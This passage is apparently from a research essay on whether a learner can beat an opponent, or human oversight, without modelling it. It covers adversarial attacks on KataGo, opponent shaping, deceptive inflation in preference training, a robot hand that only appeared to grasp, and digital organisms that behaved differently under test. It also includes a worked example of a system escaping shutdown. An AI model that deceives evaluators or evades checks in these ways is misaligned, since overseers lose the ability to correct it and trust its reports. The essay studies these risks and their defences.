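Some simple scripts won without any simulation. One played random legal moves around the edge of the board. As White, it won 45 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, and every game against an older KataGo network. The older network also lost every game to a script that played random moves over the whole board. The ban on early passing stopped nearly all of these wins, so the scripts were probably exploiting the same mistake as the first attacker. They were harmless once KataGo used at least four visits.

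The attacker in the robot experiments had only the play and the result to learn from, so those experiments are better evidence that a learner can beat an opponent without a model of it. The KataGo case shows more clearly that great skill does not remove such weaknesses.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in late 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with a ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. For the second defence, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of network from KataGo's. The new program reached professional strength, and they estimate that it plays at the level of the top humans when it searches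 enough.

New attackers beat all three. The table shows how often they won when the defending program used 65,536 visits per move.

| Defence | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| practice from ring positions | 56% |
| nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| vision transformer | 78% |

All three attackers still used a ring, but with different shapes and stones inside it. A person would find each version about as easy to stop as the original. The defended KataGo networks learnt to beat the attackers they had trained against, but not the next variation. Another attacker used a trick without a ring. KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing.

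The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a fresh attacker that won 81 per cent of games against KataGo at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. They think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but producing attacks takes a lot of computing. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders.

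The cause of the flaw is only partly understood. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by one stone, which completed or broke the ring. A few groups of activations in the 26th layer of KataGo's network changed sharply between the two, and retraining on ring positions altered the same groups. KataGo's developer had suggested that the network evaluates the safety of stones by a local method that fails on large groups, perhaps because the network is convolutional and builds up its view of the board from small patches. However, the vision transformer made the same mistake without being convolutional.

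Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may settle on a way of judging groups that works in those games but fails badly on rings. This fits results from *Overcooked*, where agents trained by self-play did well with copies of themselves but badly with people.

### Steering an opponent that learns

All these victims were frozen, and a victim that kept learning might stop losing to the same attack. But an attacker can also exploit the way its opponent learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping.

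Earlier shaping methods gave the learner a model of how the opponent learns. LOLA, the best known, uses the opponent's parameters to calculate how the opponent's next learning step will change its play, and chooses its own play accordingly. *Leading the Pack* (2023) contrasts this with model-free shaping, in which the learner plays a series of games while the opponent updates after each one. The learner remembers the earlier games but changes its own weights only after the whole series.

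*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) treats such a series as a single longer game. Each move in this game is a choice of strategy for the next episode, and the reward is the shaper's total over all the episodes. The opponent's strategy changes, but its rule for learning stays fixed, so that rule becomes part of the environment, just as a frozen opponent's strategy does within a single episode.

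They tested the method on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In their version, each player scores −1 in a round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player scores 0 and the other scores −3. The opponent below is a "naive" learner, which improves its own score and treats the other player as a fixed part of the world.

| Learner | Its average score | Naive opponent's score |
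|---|---|---|
| another naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| model-free shaper | −0.51 | −2.14 |

The shaper did much better than LOLA, even though LOLA had an exact model of how the opponent learnt. The shaper copied the opponent's last move until the opponent had learnt to cooperate, then alternated between outright defection and the kind of extortion that Weis and colleagues' agents learnt. Lu and colleagues suspect that LOLA did worse because it plans for only one learning step.

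Lu and colleagues' shaper also exploited LOLA itself, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. This result is less robust, because they trained the shaper in two ways and reported the better one. With the other, the two sides scored almost the same.

The shaper had no model of how its opponent learnt, but in this game it received the opponent's complete current strategy, which takes only a few numbers to describe. A second game, the Coin Game, is a fairer test because the shaper saw only the effects of the opponent's past actions. Two players collect red and blue coins on a small grid. A player gains one point for taking any coin and loses two when the other player takes a coin of its colour. The shaper averaged 44.26 points to the opponent's −24.62, and the opponent learnt to leave more of the shaper's coins alone.

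*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) adapts the approach to language models and gives the shaper a running text summary of both players' actions. These shapers start with what a language model has learnt about people, so they can't show what a learner with no concept of an opponent would do.

The attackers and shapers had quite different information about their opponents:

| Learner | Information about the opponent | What stayed fixed |
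|---|---|---|
| robot attacker (Gleave and colleagues) | the opponent's joint positions and the result | the opponent's policy |
| Go attacker (Wang and colleagues) | KataGo's network, which it could run on any position | the opponent's policy |
| shaper in the prisoner's dilemma (Lu and colleagues) | the opponent's current strategy | the opponent's learning rule |
| shaper in the Coin Game (Lu and colleagues) | the opponent's past play | the opponent's learning rule |

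### Are the attacker's weights a model of its victim?

In Conant and Ashby's weak sense, where a list of good responses is already a model, none of these learners is ignorant of its opponent, because training turns the attacker's weights into a model of its victim. Training against a different runner would have produced different weights, so the weights carry information about this one.

A door key carries information about its lock in the same way. A locksmith could measure the key's cuts and work out the pin heights. But the key can only open that lock, and it would not help anyone predict what the lock would do after a repair.

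The robot attacker is much like the key, and its collapse is a fitted response, the lowest of the four grades. The attacker can see the runner's joints, so it may well track how the runner is moving, but its training did not require it to represent what kind of runner it faced. When the researchers blinded the runner, the attacker went from winning 86 per cent of games to losing 99 per cent.

The passing attacker's network in Go could forecast the mistake of its victim, KataGo. Just before the end of the game, it estimated the attacker's chance of winning at 98.6 per cent, and the true figure was 98.8 per cent. KataGo estimated its own chance at over 99.5 per cent. The attacker's forecast was right only because KataGo was about to pass, so the attacker's network must have held some information about how KataGo plays.

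Still, this attacker does not seem to have tracked which opponent it was playing. It trained against one version of KataGo at a time. For much of its training it beat both an older version and the latest one more than 90 per cent of the time, but as it kept training against the latest, its win rate against the older one fell to about 22 per cent. It seems to have overwritten its old response with the new one, whereas a learner that tracked its opponent's version could have kept a separate response for each.

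The few wins against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo don't require anything more general, because those programs share KataGo's weakness. The original ring attacker won 2.5 per cent of its games against the vision transformer, a program that did not exist when the attacker was trained. The human expert adapted far better, but he was much stronger at ordinary Go, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of understanding the trick.

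Poor transfer is good evidence that the attacker lacks a general concept of opponents. It is weaker evidence against a detailed model of KataGo alone, because such a model would also be of little use against other opponents. To find out whether the attacker attributed a mental state to KataGo, researchers could probe the attacker's network for KataGo's view of the ring, as Zhu and colleagues probed for Noor's view of the milk. But in the robot and Go studies, researchers examined activations only in the victims.

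The shapers probably reach the second grade. To switch from copying to exploitation at the right time, a shaper has to respond to how cooperative its opponent has become. It could read this from its input in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the Coin Game the shaper had to infer it from play, unless it followed a fixed timetable that suited this kind of learner. Lu and colleagues did not test whether it was inferring cooperativeness or following a timetable.

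The objection also creates a problem for anyone who wants to build an AI that is ignorant of people. If fitted weights count as a model, a system acquires a model of people whenever it learns from their reactions, and no filter on its training data could prevent that. If they don't, a system can still beat an opponent without having a model of it.

### What the attacks need

An adversarial policy depends on its opponent repeating the same mistake. Gleave and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a system and then freeze it. Tseng and colleagues instead suggest defending the victim by updating it while the attacker is still learning. This would not always be safe because, as shaping shows, a predictable way of updating can also become a weakness.

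The attacks also took many games to learn, about 92,000 for the passing attacker and about a million for the ring attacker. Human judges would probably notice long before that. Trial and error also needs some early success, which a beginner never gets against a superhuman player. Wang and colleagues therefore started the attacker against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved. This was possible because KataGo's developers publish its whole training history.

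But an attacker can run the trials on a public copy, where nobody is watching and losing has no consequences, and then use the result on a private system with similar weaknesses. The Go expert needed only the records of games against KataGo, and other players have since used the ring to beat FineArt, whose code is not public.

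## Can a learner defeat human oversight without a concept of the overseer?

Human overseers rarely give a system anything like the million practice games that the ring attacker played against KataGo. But they do repeat themselves. They reward some outputs and reject others, week after week, and their decisions determine which behaviour survives. That might be enough for a system to escape correction with no idea who is correcting it. The argument runs as follows:

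1. Overseers control a system by deciding what to reward, correct, keep or release.
2. Their decisions follow patterns, and so do their mistakes. Someone who judges bridges from photographs will miss the same kinds of crack every time.
3. Training makes behaviour more common if it fits those patterns, whatever the reason for them.
4. Harmful behaviour that overseers regularly miss can therefore spread, even if nothing in the system represents the overseers.

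Behaviour that defeats oversight can spread, but only if it first appears by chance, it receives at least as much reward as harmless behaviour, and the overseers keep making the same mistake.

### How fast a hidden fault could spread

Suppose a developer runs many versions of a system, all of them faulty. In each round, reviewers catch the ordinary version 50 per cent of the time, but a rare version, whose fault is harder to see, only 5 per cent of the time. They delete whatever they catch, and the developer replaces it with copies of the survivors.

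If the rare version starts at 1 in 1,000, its odds are 1 to 999. In each round 95 per cent of its copies survive, compared with 50 per cent for the ordinary version, so its odds grow by a factor of 0.95 / 0.50, or 1.9. After *n* rounds the odds are 1.9ⁿ / 999.

| Rounds | Share of the rare version |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 11 | 54% |
| 15 | 94% |

The rare version becomes the majority after 11 rounds without learning anything. Its share grows because the reviewers keep deleting its rivals.

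After five rounds, the rare version has reached only 2.4 per cent. If the reviewers then switch to a check that catches both versions equally often, its share stays the same. If the new check catches the rare version 50 per cent of the time and the other 5 per cent, five more rounds bring the rare version back to 1 in 1,000.

The rare version's share grows faster when reviewers get better at catching ordinary faults. If they catch the ordinary version 99 per cent of the time but miss the rare one as often as before, the ratio of rare to ordinary grows 95-fold each round. Far fewer faulty systems survive each round, but after two rounds the rare version makes up 90 per cent of the survivors.

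The example leaves out systems with no fault. If reviewers never reject a sound version, the ratio of copies with the hidden fault to sound copies falls by 5 per cent a round. The faulty copies can gain on the sound ones only if something makes up for that loss. For instance, if faulty designs are cheaper and the developer therefore makes 10 per cent more copies of them, the ratio grows by a factor of 0.95 × 1.1, or about 1.05, a round. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether good behaviour is hard to find and whether the hidden fault brings an advantage that outweighs the rejections.

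### Plants that people overlook

Plants have no model of anything, so they are a good place to look for escape without understanding. *Fritillaria delavayi* is a mountain herb whose bulbs people in China have used in medicine for more than 2,000 years. A kilogram of dried bulbs takes over 3,500 plants. Some populations are a conspicuous green and others are grey or brown. In *Commercial harvesting has driven the evolution of camouflage in an alpine plant*, Niu, Stevens and Sun compared leaf colour with the colour of the surrounding rocks in eight populations. The leaves matched the rocks more closely where people collected more of the plants (a rank correlation of −0.84 between harvesting and colour difference).

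That figure counts every plant as a separate data point, but the harvest records cover only seven populations and six recent years, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Grazing could also have favoured camouflage in the past. Niu and colleagues found few signs that any animal eats the plant now, but they say more work is needed to rule animals out.

Rice farmers in Asia have had a similar effect on a weed. They traditionally weed by hand and pull up whatever stands out. *Hiding in plain sight* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2019) describes a form of barnyard grass that grows upright on green stems, like rice, whereas the common form sprawls and often has red stems. Kenneth Olsen, a biologist who worked on the genetic study behind the article, attributes the resemblance to hundreds of generations of weeding.

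Software can do this much faster. *CamoEvo* describes a program that breeds camouflage patterns using the responses of living observers, and reports effective camouflage within a few generations. In *Adapting genetic algorithms for artificial evolution of visual patterns*, wild birds attacked artificial prey bearing such patterns, and the order of the attacks guided the next generation. Human volunteers repeated the trials on screen. The observers' responses drive the breeding, so the software does not need a theory of how birds or people see.

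These cases support the argument well for one kind of check, where a person glances at something and decides whether to remove it. An overseer who can run tests, ask questions and come back the next day is harder to get past.

### The hand that seemed to grasp

A simulated robot hand did a similar thing to its human raters in 2017. The method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues. People without special expertise compared pairs of short clips. The robot trained on rewards from a scoring network, as the article-summarising model later did.

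OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a robot meant to grasp an object placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

OpenAI's account does not describe the policy's internals, but the task does not seem to require a concept of a viewer. The policy earned more reward for clips in which the object appeared to be in the hand, and it learnt a movement that produced such clips. On this reading, the movement is a response fitted to the reward.

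But the scoring network is a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense, and the policy trained against that network. In another of the project's tasks, a backflip, a person spent less than an hour comparing clips while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience. So the hand is like the Go attacker, which trained against a copy of KataGo's network. The policy may well have contained no model of people, but it learned with the help of a component that predicted their judgements.

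### Rewarding what an evaluator can see

The raters saw only part of what happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this situation mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the learner sees the full state of the world, while the evaluator sees only some of it, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer whichever outcome seems better given that belief. The training method then treats the evaluator's preferences as if the evaluator had seen everything.

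Suppose a flawless bridge is worth 10 and a badly flawed one 2. An AI can submit either a decent design with a visible blemish, worth 6, or a badly flawed design with a clean report. No flawless design is possible for this site, but the reviewer doesn't know that. If the reviewer thinks that 75 per cent of clean reports describe flawless bridges and the rest describe badly flawed ones, they will value the flawed design at 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2, or 8. Training on the reviewer's choices will then favour it over the blemished one. If the reviewer thinks the share is below half, training will favour the blemished design.

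Too little trust causes a different problem. Suppose the AI can produce a flawless bridge after all, worth 10, with a short clean report. The reviewer thinks that only 25 per cent of such reports describe flawless bridges, so he values the bridge at 4. Exhaustive documentation would prove that the bridge is flawless but would waste 3 points' worth of time and money. The reviewer would correctly value the documented bridge at 7, so training favours it over the better, undocumented one.

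Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that training which settles on the wrong policy must produce at least one of the two, provided that each state of the world always looks the same to the evaluator. The proof is short. Let *J* be a policy's average true value and *J*_obs the value it appears to have. Let *E*⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates outcomes, and *E*⁻ the average amount by which the evaluator underestimates them. Then

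*J*_obs = *J* + *E*⁺ − *E*⁻.

If no policy both looks best and is best, the policy that looks best has a higher *J*_obs and a lower *J* than the policy that is best, so its *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ must be higher. The evaluator therefore overestimates it more, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimates it less, which is overjustification.

This proof applies equally to a policy that has only learnt which outcomes earn approval and to one that understands the evaluator's beliefs, because it does not depend on what the policy represents about the evaluator. Lang and colleagues also extend the result to direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on people's choices without a separate scoring network, so the learner does not need such a network either.

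The result describes what training would settle on with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. It doesn't show that a real learner will reach that outcome, or that it could do so without a concept of the overseer. If the evaluator sees enough to rank the policies correctly, the problem does not arise.

Lang and colleagues ran small experiments with a simulated evaluator who reads only the log of an AI assistant that installs software. In one example, the assistant switched between honest and misleading logs exactly where the theory predicted. Training that took account of what the evaluator could see found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of the three to luck. In the fourth case, the evaluator's choices did not contain enough information to tell a good policy from a bad one.

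### Organisms that behaved differently under test

A check can fail in a related way when it observes a system only under special conditions. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) describes an experiment by Charles Ofria, who studied small programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his software paused, measured the mutant's speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

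The organisms' copying speed stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. They had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared, so the test never recorded their true speed.

He changed the test so that its inputs varied as they did in the normal environment. This helped but did not end the problem, because some organisms now behaved differently from one run to the next, and a single test could not reliably catch them. He solved it by following each line of descent in the normal environment and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

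These organisms never encountered Ofria, and his purpose affected them only through which mutants disappeared. This is one of the best examples of a population getting around a researcher's intentions without any knowledge of him, but it is an anecdote without published rates, and the population went through a great many mutations. The check was also a program standing in for a person. A person watching the test might have wondered why the organisms had stopped copying themselves.

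### Selection across redesigns

Kumar and Garrabrant consider the pressure from repeated audits and repairs much weaker than optimisation inside the system, because an AI developer tests far fewer systems than Ofria did.

The earlier calculation supports them for small numbers of versions. If a developer builds only 20, the chance that at least one is the 1-in-1,000 version is about 2 per cent. If the engineers throw away each rejected system, start afresh, and stop at the first that passes, the system they accept has the well-hidden fault with probability (0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.5), or 0.19 per cent, however many attempts they make. The odds compound only if each new version inherits the behaviour of earlier ones, as it does when engineers patch a system that nearly passed.

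Selection across versions can also favour behaviour that training inside each version would not produce. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had agents play a prisoner's dilemma against their own previous move. Cooperating loses an agent half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. The researchers trained the agents to maximise only the current round's score, so they should always defect, and with ordinary training they nearly always did.

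Krueger and colleagues then trained many agents side by side, and at intervals replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Under this setup, the agents often cooperated. The training inside each agent still rewarded only the current round, but agents that cooperated tended to have higher scores when the best were chosen for copying. Larger groups and more frequent replacement made the effect stronger. The outer selection rewarded effects that unfold over a longer time, so it was more than a weak version of the inner training.

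They found something similar in a simulated news service. A small network received the current user's type and was scored on how well it predicted which article the user would click on. Seeing an article increased that type of user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The network could therefore score higher by predicting better or by ending up with users who were easier to predict.

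When Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommendation networks together and selected the most accurate every ten steps, accuracy rose faster. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. If the users had been reviewers, selection might likewise have favoured systems that made the reviewers easier to please. Each network received the users' types but no information about how its recommendations had changed the users.

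This is a toy model. The simulated users would have changed no matter what the network did, so the finding is only that selection increased the change, and only for networks with more than 60 per cent accuracy. Below that level, the selected networks changed their users less than the others did.

The researchers also moved the learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that whichever learner came next benefited from an earlier one's cooperation. This removed most of the unwanted behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma but did not work well in the news service.

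### Keeping a check out of training

If a check becomes less reliable with repeated use, developers could save their best one for the end. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* illustrates the difference with a prize for translating a phrase into French. If the person offering the prize stops passers-by and asks for a translation on the spot, the winner will probably be a French speaker. But if a poster a street earlier shows them the phrase, the prize will go to the next person with translation software.

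In the example with the two versions, using the check once raises the chance of the hidden fault from 1 in 1,000 to 1.9 in 1,000, a small enough increase to accept for a final test. But a final test cannot do much if good systems are rare. In another example from the same essay, 1 per cent of systems are safe, and safe systems are twice as likely to pass as unsafe ones. A system that passes then has only about a 2 per cent chance of being safe.

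Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary program for inferring the layers of rock underground from the echoes of explosions. Its answers scored very well on a standard geological measure, but an expert said that nobody with any experience of seismic data could take them for solutions. His judgment had played no part in the selection, so the search had adapted only to the measure. If the researchers had bred each new generation from layouts he found plausible, his opinion would have become less and less useful as a check.

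The separation is hard to maintain in practice. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the essay on detectors, points out that ordinary training objectives already include many safety-related measures. A final reviewer may share blind spots with the people who supplied the training feedback, and training will already have adapted to some of those blind spots.

### New overseers and single chances

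The selection argument holds only if the overseers keep making the same mistakes, and barnyard grass may show what happens when they don't. The common form of the weed is a serious problem in the United States, but the form that imitates rice has never become widespread in the country's main rice-growing region. Olsen suspects this is because American farmers use machines, which don't pick out weeds by eye. This is speculation about a single weed, but it fits the calculation, in which a hidden fault loses its advantage once the check changes.

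A new overseer does not always add a new kind of check, though. Niu and colleagues asked 542 people to find the mountain herb in photographs online. They took longer to find the plants that blended in better, and presumably few of them had ever collected herbs. Camouflage that evolved under pressure from herb collectors also worked on other people because people have much the same eyes. Reviewers with similar training and the same tools may also share blind spots.

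Overseers who learn from their mistakes are a greater obstacle. Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator never changes, but a real reviewer who saw a bridge collapse after a clean report would trust the next clean report less. In the example above, the honest design wins once that trust drops below 50 per cent.

Knowing how the system behaves would help even more. Lang and colleagues show that the gap between apparent and true value disappears if the evaluator knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly, because the evaluator could then work out the policy's value without seeing any results. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves something similar for an AI that is still learning. A person who knows where the AI started and how it updates can keep well-calibrated, though less certain, beliefs about the world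 even if it restricts what they see. Nobody has such complete knowledge of a large neural network, so this is more an ideal than a practical defence. Still, it suggests that whether a learner defeats oversight may depend as much on how well the overseers understand it as on how well it understands them.

Emmons and colleagues show that an assistant with exactly the same goals as a person may sometimes do best by letting that person see less, for example because the person makes fewer errors when the choice is simpler. Restricted information is therefore not always a warning sign.

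The argument that a system needs a concept of people is strongest when the system gets only one chance. Suppose it could escape shutdown only by getting ten steps right, and the right choice at each step depended on which of four ways its overseers would react. Guessing would succeed about once in a million attempts (1 in 4¹⁰). Training might find the sequence over many attempts if partial progress earned some reward, but it could not do so in a single attempt. A system that predicted each reaction correctly 90 per cent of the time would succeed on its first attempt in about 35 per cent of cases.

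Such predictions do not strictly require a concept of people, since a system might base them on what it knows about agents in general or on experience with similar overseers. But as far as anyone can tell, the plants, the organisms and the robot hand had no such knowledge. In all three cases the successful behaviour came from many rounds of trial and correction, so none is an example of beating an unfamiliar and adaptable overseer at the first attempt.

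### Why today's language models cannot test the claim

Lang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Scheurer and colleagues in which GPT-4 behaved deceptively in a simulated environment. Like today's language models, GPT-4 had learnt a great deal about people from text, so its behaviour cannot show what a system without that knowledge would have done.

The same goes for experiments that train language models on feedback. Emmons and colleagues cite two from 2024, by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues, as evidence that optimising for human feedback teaches models to mislead people, although the second used simulated users. The models may have used what they knew about people, or training may have just reinforced whatever earned good feedback. Results that consist only of the models' answers are compatible with both explanations.
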